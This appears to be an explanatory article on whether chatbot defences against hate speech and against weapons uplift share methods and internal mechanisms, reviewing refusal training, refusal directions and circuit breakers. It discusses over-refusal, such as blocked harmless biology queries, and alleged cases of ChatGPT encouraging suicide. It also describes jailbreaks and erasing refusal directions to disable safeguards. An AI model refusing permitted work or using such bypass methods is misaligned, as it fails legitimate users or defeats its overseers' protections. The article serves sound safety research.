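# Do defences against offensive AI outputs and defences against weapons misuse share technical roots?

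## Offensive outputs, weapons uplift and the claim of shared roots

The companies behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude try to stop them from producing harmful text. Some of this work targets offensive content, such as racist abuse, sexual material involving children, and messages that push a distressed person towards suicide. Other work aims to stop the chatbots from helping anyone make a biological weapon or mount a large cyberattack. The same developers do both, often with the same techniques, and some researchers see a single underlying problem. Brauner and Chan, for example, have argued that everyday and catastrophic harms from AI share a "common core". Whether the defences share one is a narrower question, and answering it requires some knowledge of how developers build a chatbot and where in that process they add safeguards.

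### How developers build and guard a chatbot

A chatbot starts as a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers run the network on billions or trillions of examples, many of them text from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network gets something wrong. This takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific survey by more than 100 independent experts. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Its training data may have included both racist forums and virology papers, and it will continue text of either kind. Developers often filter out some hateful text and some dangerous technical material before training, but a good deal of both can get through.

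Developers then train the base model further so that it behaves like an assistant. They show it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Safety training is the part of this work that deals with harm. If raters score a polite refusal above a helpful answer to a request for nerve gas, the model learns to refuse such requests. The same procedure teaches it to refuse requests for slurs. In adversarial training, developers also construct attacks on their own model and train it to handle them.

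Developers build a system around the model, with a chat window, web access and often some filters. One such filter is a safety classifier, usually a separate, smaller AI system that flags harmful material in the user's request or the model's answer. The system can then block the exchange or pass the request to a less capable model, an arrangement that Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) calls a fallback.

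Some users try to bypass these safeguards with jailbreaks, which are inputs or methods that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works across most or all harmful requests of a given kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a crowdsourcing project that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which covers models released up to October 2025, records a universal jailbreak for every system the institute had tested. A safeguard's robustness is how well it holds against people trying to defeat it. The institute measures this by the time an expert needs to break through, which can be minutes or many hours. Because any single safeguard can fail, developers stack several, a practice called defence-in-depth.

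### Harm in the text and harm in its use

Offensive output is text or images that do harm by being produced or seen. *AILuminate* (2025), a chatbot safety benchmark from MLCommons, classes a response as hateful if it demeans or dehumanises people on the basis of sensitive personal characteristics. A grader needs little more than the response and the surrounding conversation to apply that rule.

Weapons uplift is help that makes a person more able to build a weapon or mount a major cyberattack than they would be with other sources. Here the harm lies in what a reader goes on to do, and in how much of it they could have done anyway. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, apply the idea to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and they take public tools such as a search engine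 as the point of comparison. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a simple ratio:

U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it)

A U of 1 means the model added nothing, and a U of 5 means people did five times as well with the model as without it. If they could not do the task at all without the model, the denominator is zero and U goes to infinity, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given someone a new capability.

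The ratio can also fall below 1. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, while the rest also had leading chatbots without the safety classifiers. In the chatbot group 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% in the internet group, so U was about 0.8. Only nine people completed them, so the margin of error is very wide, and a later analysis that pooled all the tasks suggested a modest benefit of around 1.4-fold. Results like this are one reason *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label, because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does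 not always support.

This was partly because the models frequently gave participants wrong genetic sequences and wrong reagents. A false weapons recipe may give no uplift, and might even waste a would-be attacker's time, whereas a slur is offensive even when it is badly written. Gupta and colleagues found a related gap. Model-assisted plans in their study sometimes earned expert-level ratings as instruction across the CBRN domains, but the team could confirm material uplift only for radiological weapons. The UK AI Security Institute similarly cautions that a model's compliance with a request in its jailbreak tests does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

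The evidence of weapons uplift is stronger for work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert comparison. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, takes this as a sign that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical lab work. The chatbots in the laboratory trial are also well over a year old now. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its assessments showed its model Fable 5 could give significant uplift to someone developing a biological weapon.

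The baseline for measuring weapons uplift can also change. Before releasing its model Beam, the AI company Reflection compared novices who used it with novices who used another AI model, Kimi K3, to find out how much Beam would add to the existing risk. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gave material help, though the trial was too small to settle much. With this kind of baseline, the same instructions can provide less uplift once a better tool becomes public, whereas racist abuse does not become milder when more of it is available.

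Developers can't run an eight-week trial for every answer their chatbot gives, but they can write rules about text and train a model or a classifier to follow them. Handled this way, the two problems start to look alike. *AILuminate* puts hate, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons on one list of twelve hazards and tests each with the same number of prompts. It states that the list concerns hazardous content and was not developed to assess the risk of actual harm. The gap between content and harm is fairly small for hate speech, but it can be the whole problem for weapons.

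### Four test cases

Any harm a racist joke does happens when someone reads it, and nobody has to act on it. The harm doesn't depend on whether the joke is funny or hard to find elsewhere. Context matters somewhat. The rules of *AILuminate* allow a character in a story to say things that the chatbot may not say in conversation, and they allow hateful views to appear in educational material. But that context is usually in the conversation itself, so it is available to a grader or a classifier.

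Encouragement of suicide is harder to classify. The worst harm comes from what the reader does afterwards, which is somewhat like uplift. But encouragement influences the reader's will and need not give them any new information, and the person in danger is the reader. These differences seem enough to class it as offensive output, though the fit isn't perfect. The self-harm rule in *AILuminate* covers responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" the act, and enabling means adding to what someone is able to do. A chatbot that supplied a method would be giving a kind of uplift, though with one life at risk.

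This case also shows that "everyday" describes how ordinary the conversations are, not how serious the harm is. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). In October the legal group Tech Justice Law announced three more lawsuits against the company, over the death of a 15-year-old and over harm to users' mental health. These claims come from one side, but they allege that people died after conversations of a sort that millions of users could have, with no weapon or technical secret involved.

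Instructions for a small explosive cause harm when someone uses them, so they work like weapons uplift, but on too small a scale to count as catastrophic misuse, which means the deliberate use of AI for mass harm. Rule-writers therefore classify them differently. Gupta and colleagues count only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks aimed at 100 or more casualties, which excludes a small bomb by both weapon type and scale. *AILuminate* lists "high-yield" explosives beside nerve gas and anthrax, which seems to leave a small device to its categories for violent crime or illegal weapons. Anthropic's usage policy names improvised explosive devices in the same clause as CBRN weapons.

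The small explosive is also a somewhat awkward case for the idea of a baseline. The guidance in *AILuminate* generally allows a chatbot to share common knowledge that a search engine would turn up. It makes an exception for bomb-making recipes, which it says AI systems should avoid even though they are on the internet. With a search engine as the baseline, such a recipe might have a U close to 1. The rule forbids it because of what the text is, just as a rule against slurs does.

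Knowledge or tasks that serve both legitimate and harmful ends are called dual use. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen the vaccine should prevent, and that of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure whose developers began by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A vaccine maker and someone who wants to start an outbreak could ask the same question about growing a virus, word for word, and the correct answer could also be the same. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes the underlying capability as "value neutral" and says it becomes risky only through someone's intentions and actions.

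Careful reading won't settle a case like that, so developers tend either to block too much or to check who is asking. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries, accepting that many harmless ones would fall back to a weaker model. The August update cut those biology fallbacks by about 85%, but questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and the company wants to open a separate route for researchers through trusted access. Refusing or blocking a harmless request is called over-refusal, and here it hinders people who develop medicines. Cybersecurity has the same problem, since finding a flaw in software is a step towards both exploiting and fixing it. The racist joke raises no quite comparable problem. The nearest case is a historian or novelist who needs hateful language on the page, and they can usually show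 in the request what they need it for.

### Three claims about shared roots

The claim that defences against offensive output and defences against weapons misuse have the same roots could mean at least three things, and people easily take evidence for one as evidence for another.

The claim of shared roots could mean that the methods are the same. Developers use refusal training, classifiers, data filtering and unlearning (changing a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge or behaviour), and they could use each of these against both slurs and weapons recipes. This version of the claim is the easiest to check, because it only requires looking at what developers do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) offer some support for it in *What Is AI Safety?* They argue that research on bias and toxicity belongs to the same field as research on large-scale terrorism, since both aim to reduce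 harm from AI. In their survey of techniques, a safety evaluation might test for hate speech or for instructions to synthesise dangerous compounds, and a data filter might remove hateful text or dual-use information. But they are arguing about what the field should include, and shared aims and methods don't establish what happens inside a model.

A different claim is that both defences use the same internal machinery. When a model declines to write a slur and declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, one internal process might produce both refusals, or two separate processes might produce similar wording. Researchers can't tell which from the wording alone, so they have to examine the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it handles a request. If the machinery is shared, improving it might strengthen both defences, but an attack that disabled it might also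 defeat both.

The remaining claim is that robustness carries over from one area to the other. This is probably the claim that matters most to anyone deciding where to spend a safety budget. The weak version is that models that resist attackers in one area tend to resist them in the other. The strong version is that hardening a model in one area makes it harder to break in the other. The weak version could be true without the strong one, because a careful company might work hard on everything. The UK AI Security Institute thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources put into them, which is compatible with that explanation.

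Defences against offensive outputs and defences against weapons misuse could use the same methods without robustness in one carrying over to the other. Suppose a building has the same brand of lock on its front and back doors. The owner maintains the front lock, hires a locksmith to try to pick it every month, and replaces parts whenever the locksmith succeeds. Nobody has touched the back lock in ten years, so a burglar could get through it in a minute.

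Something similar happens with real models. The UK AI Security Institute found that experts needed much more time to jailbreak a model for biological misuse than to jailbreak the same model for other malicious requests. It attributes this partly to safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, that cover only one category of request, and adds that a category with few harmless uses may be easier to defend. The comparison with the two doors is loose, because developers had added separate safeguards against biological misuse as well as maintaining existing ones, and "other malicious requests" is a broader group than offensive output. Still, a tester who had tried only the biology questions would have greatly overestimated the model's protection against other malicious requests.

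Companies' published plans also give the two areas unequal attention. In 2025, twelve developers issued or updated frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage serious risks from their most capable models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most such frameworks concentrate on CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that act autonomously, and only a minority cover harms such as child sexual exploitation or large-scale discrimination. Companies have other policies for everyday harms, so a harm left out of a framework is not necessarily neglected. But if robustness in one area does not carry over to the other, progress under these frameworks will do little for the harms they leave out, even where the methods are identical.

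## Refusal training and what refusal looks like inside a model

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, so the ability to refuse is in the model's weights rather than in a separate filter. Developers can use one training procedure for their whole list of harms, which makes refusal training a good place to start looking for shared roots.

### From a written policy to a refusal

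*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's safety training, which begins with written policies. Every training request that touches on safety belongs to a category, such as erotic content, privacy or "illicit wrongdoing", and each category has a specification of which answers are safe. Biological and cyber risks fall under illicit wrongdoing, while hate speech has its own category.

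To get examples of good answers, the developers then attach the relevant specification to a request and tell a reasoning model (one that writes out its thinking before it answers) to consult it. They keep both the reasoning and the answer, and use another model as a judge to throw out answers that break the specification. They remove the specification from the request before training the chatbot on these examples, so the chatbot has to learn to produce the same reasoning and answer without seeing the specification.

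The chatbot then goes through reinforcement learning, in which another AI system, called a reward model, scores its answers. In OpenAI's older approach, which it used for its model o3, the score depended on whether the chatbot fully answered safe requests and refused unsafe ones.

None of these steps is specific to weapons or slurs. Requests for a racist joke and for a pathogen recipe fall under different written policies, but training on both can go through the same stages of the same run, and it adjusts the same weights. In refusal training, then, the two defences use the same methods. The difference in policy matters most when a request could be innocent.

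### Judging the answer instead of the request

A model that learns when to refuse has to guess what the user wants. Yuan and colleagues give the example of two requests for the same technical details about setting off a firework compound from a distance. One read like an engineering exercise, while the other sounded slightly more like someone wanting help with a device. o3 answered the first in full and refused the second, even though any danger from the details would be the same in both cases.

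Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores the answer instead. Each answer gets a reward

r = h × s

where s is a safety score from 0 to 1 for how well the answer keeps to the policy, and h is a helpfulness score from 0 to 1. Suppose someone asks a question about viruses that could come from a vaccine maker or from an attacker (the scores here are invented). A complete laboratory protocol might get h = 1 but s = 0, so its reward is 0. A flat "I can't help with that" might get s = 1 but only h = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the working details might get s = 1 and h = 0.6, for a reward of 0.6, and training pushes the model towards answers like that one. Because h also counts indirect help, a refusal that explains itself and suggests something safe can do fairly well too.

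This suits dual-use questions because the model no longer has to choose between answering fully and refusing. OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit wrongdoing to match. The test is now whether an answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action", which is very close to uplift. However, a reward model that reads only text can't check whether a recipe would work. Under the policy, the model can answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods, but not a guide. Stated intent still counts, so if a user announces a plan to blow up a building, the model refuses to give even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

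A partial answer is harder to imagine for offensive output. A general outline of an experiment may be useful and fairly safe, but a general outline of a racist tirade is mostly a milder version of it. The model can still explain why it is declining or offer to discuss the history of the prejudice, so there are helpful responses for the new reward to reinforce. But OpenAI changed its training mainly because of a problem with dual-use knowledge, and most of the dual-use requests in its tests were in the illicit category.

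To test the change, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training and gave them about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT users, covering illicit wrongdoing, erotic content, hate speech and private information. Safe-completion training made answers to dual-use requests safer and left overall safety on openly malicious ones about the same. Among the malicious requests, however, the same training improved safety on hate speech and slightly reduced it on illicit wrongdoing, though the researchers think the extra failures were mostly minor.

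On 620 requests related to biological risk, the two matched models were equally safe, and the one with safe-completion training scored about half a point higher on a four-point scale of helpfulness. Among the released models, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers to these requests carried moderate or high potential for harm, against 14.7% of GPT-5's. These two models also differ in many other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to safety training alone. OpenAI drew the main test set from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, which gives little evidence about how well the training withstands determined attempts to defeat it.

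Other researchers have moved the same way. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives.

### One direction for refusal

Finding out whether the two defences also share internal machinery requires looking at the model's activations. At each step, these form a list of several thousand numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. If requests the model refuses fall in one region and requests it answers fall in another, the direction from the second region to the first tracks refusal.

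The best-known account of this kind comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They computed the arrow with a method called difference-in-means:

r = (1/n) Σ x(hᵢ) − (1/m) Σ x(bⱼ)

Here x(hᵢ) is the activation for the i-th of n harmful requests and x(bⱼ) is the activation for the j-th of m harmless ones, all taken at the same layer and the same position in the text. The formula subtracts the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Averaging removes most of what is specific to any single request and leaves what the harmful ones have in common. Arditi and colleagues used 128 requests of each type.

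They then intervened on 13 open chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters (weights). When they added the refusal direction to the activations, the models began to refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When they erased the direction, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* that a refusal direction extracted from English requests also controlled refusals in other languages.

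Arditi and colleagues pooled harmful requests from several collections before averaging them, so their experiment could not show whether models refuse hate speech and weapons requests through different directions. An average over mixed harms yields one direction whether or not each harm has its own. If refusal did run through a single direction, refusals of slurs and refusals of weapons recipes would share a mechanism almost by definition.

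### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three open models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B). Six categories concern safety or content policy, including hate speech and assistance with crimes. Four cover requests that a model can't properly answer, for instance because they are incomplete or treat the model as a human being. The last covers over-refusals. For each direction, they used 32 requests that called for a refusal and 32 harmless ones.

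They compared the directions using cosine similarity, which measures how far two arrows point the same way:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies matching numbers and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. A value of 1 means the arrows point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

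In a toy model whose activations have only two numbers, suppose harmless requests average (1, 1), hateful requests average (4, 5) and requests for help with a crime average (5, 4). Subtracting the harmless average gives a hate direction of (3, 4) and a crime direction of (4, 3). Multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results gives 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each direction has length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24 / 25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. If incomplete requests averaged (6, 1), their direction would be (5, 0), and its cosine similarity to the hate direction would be 15 / 25 = 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees.

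In Gemma, the directions for different categories typically had similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to right angles. When Joad and colleagues recomputed a direction from fresh samples of the same category, the average similarity was 0.96 to 0.99, so sampling noise alone does not explain the differences between categories. They conclude that the directions are distinct.

That seems right, but 0.5 is still far more than chance would produce, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to right angles. But part of the resemblance could be an artefact. The researchers drew the harmless requests for ten of the 11 categories from the same pool, so anything odd about that pool would shift all ten directions the same way.

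Joad and colleagues next amplified each direction in turn on a test set of 200 requests, half harmful and half harmless. At full strength, nearly all the directions made the model refuse almost everything, which the researchers describe as a single control knob for refusal. But any two directions that make the model refuse everything at full strength will look identical there, even if their effects differ at lower strengths. The researchers acknowledge that the directions' effects remain distinguishable at moderate strengths.

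Removing directions gave less consistent results. The researchers took harmful requests that a model normally refused, drawn from all 11 categories, then removed one category's direction and counted how many refusals disappeared. In Gemma, removal undid fewer than 5% of the refusals for ten of the 11 directions. In Llama, it undid between about 14% and 39%, depending on the direction, and in Qwen between under 1% and over 70%. A direction from one category therefore transferred poorly in Gemma and unevenly in the other two models.

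The paper's main results table gives a much higher figure, 70% to 87%, for a direction built from all the categories together. But its appendix shows that the higher figures belong to directions built in other ways, one of them from a single dataset, and that the evenly mixed direction undid only 35% to 46% of refusals on average. A mixed direction still did more than most single-category ones, so the categories seem to share a common component, though it is less dominant than the main table suggests.

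To look for that component more directly, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break an activation down into a small number of active features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. For each category, they listed the 1,000 of 16,384 features that best separated refused requests from answered ones in Gemma. Between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, appeared on all 11 lists. The researchers see these as a reusable core, with a tail of features that belong to one or a few categories. The hate speech tail included features that responded to requests for ridicule, harassment and veiled threats, and the crime tail included features for how-to requests.

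A list of 1,000 features is longer than necessary, since the researchers needed only ten per category to make a model refuse more, and a long list makes overlap easier to find. The labels, written by GPT-4, are also imprecise. GPT-4 described one feature as a response to missing attachments in one dataset and to malware requests in another. A core with a tail is plausible, but the experiment can't measure their relative sizes precisely.

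### Hate speech and crime assistance

Hate speech and crime assistance had the most similar directions of all the pairs that Joad and colleagues compared in Gemma. Their cosine similarity was 0.917, or an angle of about 24 degrees. Directions computed from fresh samples within either category had a similarity of about 0.99, or 8 degrees, so the two categories' directions are very close but not the same.

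| Experiment | Hate speech | Crime assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Amplifying the category's direction moderately: share of harmful / harmless requests refused (Gemma) | 98% / 65% | 98% / 66% |
| Removing a general safety direction: share of requests in the category still refused (Gemma / Llama / Qwen) | 0% / 2% / 11% | 0% / 11% / 4% |
| Removing the category's own direction: share of refusals undone across all 11 categories (Gemma / Llama / Qwen) | 0.4% / 19.1% / 6.5% | 14.1% / 39.1% / 48.3% |

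The amplification result is more informative than the full-strength one because the categories still differed at this moderate strength. The direction for incomplete requests, for example, made the model refuse 92% of harmful requests but only 38% of harmless ones. But the directions for hate speech and crime assistance were almost indistinguishable.

Perhaps the best evidence of shared machinery is that removing a general safety direction nearly eliminated refusals of both hate speech and crime assistance. It did not eliminate all refusal, since the same models still refused 40% to 47% of requests that treated them as human. The researchers chose the test requests because Gemma refused them, so Llama and Qwen might have answered some of them even without the intervention, which weakens the evidence.

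The last row, however, shows that removing the crime direction undid many more refusals than removing the hate direction did in all three models, even though the angle between the two directions is small. This may be because the crime requests covered more varied subtypes, so their average captured more of what refusals have in common, but Joad and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The overlap in features adds little evidence that the two defences share roots. At Gemma's middle layer, the list of 1,000 features for hate speech shared 951 with the list for crime assistance, but it also shared 936 with the list for requests that treat the model as human.

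None of the 11 categories isolates weapons of mass destruction, so crime assistance is only a proxy for weapons uplift. When Joad and colleagues sorted their requests by subject, "violence and weapons" was the largest of 18 subjects, at 12%, but that label doesn't distinguish knives from nerve agents. Crime assistance also differs from weapons uplift in a way that could matter, because a request for help stealing money is obviously suspicious, whereas a dangerous question about growing a virus may look like ordinary science.

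Another appendix gives some grounds for guessing where a weapons direction would lie. Joad and colleagues rewrote requests to keep the subject but change the natural reason for refusing, for instance from "this is harmful" to "I am not able to do that", and built new directions from the results. In four of six cases the model gave the new reason more often, with the largest rise being from 6 to 26 refusals out of 50. In the other two it did not. The directions therefore seem to follow the reason for refusing more than the topic. With both the hate and the crime directions, most refusals cited safety or ethics, which may be why the directions are so close. A refusal to help with a nerve agent would probably cite safety too, so its direction might well lie nearby. This is an inference about fairly small models, however, and Joad and colleagues say that larger ones may have richer circuitry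 in which the directions are more distinct.

### The wording of refusals

Models word their refusals differently for different harms, which might suggest separate mechanisms inside the model. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 16 models to 200 harmful requests in 14 categories, counting a model with and without its reasoning mode as two. Refusals on suicide and self-harm were the most caring, with more sympathy and less criticism, though about 40% still described the request as wrong in some way. Models expressed concern for the user in 23% of refusals on sex crimes and 8% of those on hate.

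Much of the variation depended on the developer rather than the type of harm. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals and usually repeated one stock sentence, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals.

An experiment on Gemma suggests that a model can change how it words a refusal without changing its decision to refuse. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared harmful requests with questions that asked the model to reveal its hidden instructions. Gemma normally refuses such questions by talking about itself, with phrases like "as a large language model". When they added the direction for harmful content, the model kept refusing but began to warn about harm and illegality. Safety vocabulary rose from about 2.6 to 10.4 matches per 100 tokens (words or parts of words), while random directions of the same size left it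 at about 1 to 2. The test used only ten questions, and the count included stock phrases such as "I cannot provide". Still, the result suggests that the differences Li and colleagues recorded need not reflect different ways of deciding.

Li and colleagues also counted how often each model refused. Their categories include hate and "indiscriminate weapons", which is closer to weapons misuse than crime assistance is. The models did not consistently refuse one category more than the other. Seven of the 16 refused a larger share of the weapons requests, eight refused a larger share of the hate requests, and one refused the same share of both. Llama-3.1-8B refused all the weapons requests and 91% of the hate requests, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 refused 50% of the weapons requests and 83% of the hate requests.

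The figure for Claude is less alarming than it looks. There were only ten weapons requests, so each one moved the rate by at least ten percentage points. Li and colleagues also left out requests that a provider's filter had blocked before the model could reply. If a filter caught the worst weapons requests, the refusal rate would have been measured only on milder ones and would have dropped, even though the whole system was well protected. The requests also contained no jailbreaks, so the counts reflect what each developer chose to have its model refuse more than how well those refusals withstand attack.

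### Recognising harm and declining to help

To refuse a request because it is harmful, a model first has to distinguish it from a harmless one. Zhao, Huang and colleagues argued in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) that recognising harm and refusing are separate processes inside the network. According to Khindkar and Povarova's summary, the paper found that harmfulness shows up mainly at the end of the user's request, and refusal in the formatting text between the request and the reply. Steering the model along the harmfulness direction also changed its behaviour differently from steering it along the refusal direction. Joad and colleagues cite similar work by Zhang and Sun (2026), who separated a direction for detecting harm from one for carrying out the refusal.

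Joad and colleagues looked for features at the last position before the reply, and they accept that they may have missed features that respond earlier, to the request itself. So the shared core of features they found may relate mostly to the act of refusing. A model could detect a hateful request from slurs and references to ethnic groups, and a weapons request using knowledge of chemistry or biology, then use the same features to refuse both.

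Khindkar and Povarova tested a version of this idea and found evidence against it, at least for the two categories of refusal they studied. Removing features linked to harmful content cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55%, while refusals to reveal hidden instructions stayed at 100%. Removing features linked to hidden instructions cut those refusals to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. The two sets of features also took effect at different depths in the network. The researchers think these results fit two separate circuits better than two detectors that feed one shared refusal mechanism.

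The study's evidence is thin, however. It examined three of Gemma's 42 layers and used 10 to 20 test requests per category. In the last of these layers, removing the harmful-content features weakened both kinds of refusal, which is roughly what would happen if they shared a final stage. The study also had no hate speech category, and a question about hidden instructions is very different from a slur. Its harmful requests put a nerve agent alongside phishing and counterfeit money, so it can't separate weapons from ordinary crime. Refusals of hate speech and weapons requests could easily share more than the two kinds of refusal it tested.

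If the two defences share a refusal stage but recognise harmful requests separately, some attacks would defeat both and others only one. Damaging the refusal stage would defeat both, as removing the general safety direction did for hate speech and crime. Disguising a dangerous virology question as routine research would get past the weapons defence, but the model would still refuse to write slurs. Similarly, training the model to recognise dangerous biology would do little for hate speech, while strengthening its tendency to refuse would affect both defences and probably its responses to some harmless requests.

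## What training on one kind of harm does to behaviour on another

In the small models that Joad and colleagues studied, refusals of hate speech and refusals of crime assistance relied on many of the same internal mechanisms. That doesn't guarantee that training on one improves the other. The direct test is to train a model on one kind of harm and measure how it behaves on another.

In a held-out-category test, researchers remove one category of harm from the training data, train on the rest, and measure how the model then handles the missing category. A common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attacker gets a harmful answer. The benefit of the training is then

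reduction = (rate before − rate after) / rate before

In a hypothetical example, attackers succeed on 60% of both hate speech and weapons requests, and developers then train the model against hate speech alone. If the success rates fall to 6% for hate speech and 12% for weapons, the reductions are 90% and 80%, so most of the protection has carried over to weapons. If the weapons rate stays near 60%, none has.

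A good result may only mean that the model has become reluctant to answer anything, so researchers also have to test it on harmless requests. It may also come from overlap between categories, since a request for malware that steals personal data concerns both malware and privacy. Some similar-looking tests keep the kinds of harm the same and hold out only individual questions or, in OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, attackers.

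### Injuries in fiction as a stand-in for catastrophe

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes an early project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that used fictional injuries to study failures that must never happen. The team had a language model write the next sentence for three-sentence excerpts from fan fiction, then trained a classifier to reject any continuation that introduced a physical injury to a character. Such injuries harm no one, but the team treated each one the classifier missed as if it were a catastrophe. They chose injuries partly because people without special training can recognise them.

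The classifier scored each continuation from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more likely injuries. The team wanted the strictest threshold that would not noticeably worsen the stories, so they asked people to compare filtered and unfiltered continuations. A preference rate of 50% would mean that people liked both equally, and the team required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to stay above 48%. This let them reject everything that scored above about 0.002. The filter threw out roughly a quarter of harmless continuations, which mattered little because the story model could write another.

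A chatbot filter could rarely use such strict thresholds, because a virologist whose question it blocks can't use the answer to a different question instead. Ziegler and colleagues say that someone would need to test whether thresholds this strict work for open-ended generation in general.

They then hardened the classifier with adversarial training. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier wrongly accepted, and GPT-3 paraphrased them. Contractors also produced more with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The team added nearly 19,000 of these examples to the training data over three rounds. With the tool, contractors took 13 minutes on average to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without it, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44.

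The hardening made no visible difference on ordinary passages. Of 100,033 such passages, 2,447 contained injuries, and the original and final classifiers each missed two. The failures contractors found in the final classifier tended to be less blatant, such as a sentence implying that a character's father had already died. But the researchers found more blatant ones when they used the tool themselves.

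Ziegler and colleagues concluded that a strict threshold can make a filter very reliable on this task with little loss of output quality, and that adversarial training helps against attacks similar to those in the training data. They did not claim to have achieved high-stakes reliability, which they define as avoiding even a single catastrophic failure in use. They called for stronger attacks and better ways to measure very rare failures. That seems right, because one contractor could still defeat the final classifier in under half an hour.

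The project found some transfer, but only between kinds of attack. Training the classifier on the contractors' unaided examples and on the paraphrases also made it harder to fool with the tool. The classifier handled only one kind of harm, so the project offers people who guard against weapons misuse lessons about method, but no evidence that a filter for violent fiction would help them directly.

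### Circuit breakers

A model trained to refuse can still produce the harmful answer if someone gets it past the refusal. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to disrupt the model as it produced the answer, whatever the request looked like.

They began with two collections of text. One contained harmful requests and answers, and the other contained ordinary conversations that they wanted the model to keep handling as before. If a model already refused harmful requests well, they added examples of refusals to the second collection so that the training would not erase this behaviour.

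Next they made two copies of the model, froze one, and ran both on the same text. At each training step they compared the activations of the two copies and adjusted the trainable copy to reduce

L = c₁ × max(0, cos(a, a′)) + c₂ × |b − b′|

Here a and a′ are the activations of the frozen and trainable copies on harmful text, and b and b′ are their activations on ordinary text. The first term is smallest when the trainable copy's activations on harmful text are at right angles to the frozen copy's. The second is smallest when the activations on ordinary text have not changed. For example, if the frozen copy's activation on harmful text were (3, 4), the trainable copy could reduce the first term to zero by changing its own to (4, −3), since 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. Training started with all the weight on the first term and gradually shifted weight to the second until the two were equal. It took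 150 steps and about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

A model with circuit breakers may start to answer a harmful request, but its activations then diverge from those that would have produced a useful answer, and the text often turns into nonsense. Across ten test conditions, nine of them attacks, the average success rate of harmful requests fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for a Mistral model and from 38.1% to 3.8% for a Llama model. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for the Mistral model and from 2.2% to 6.2% for the Llama model.

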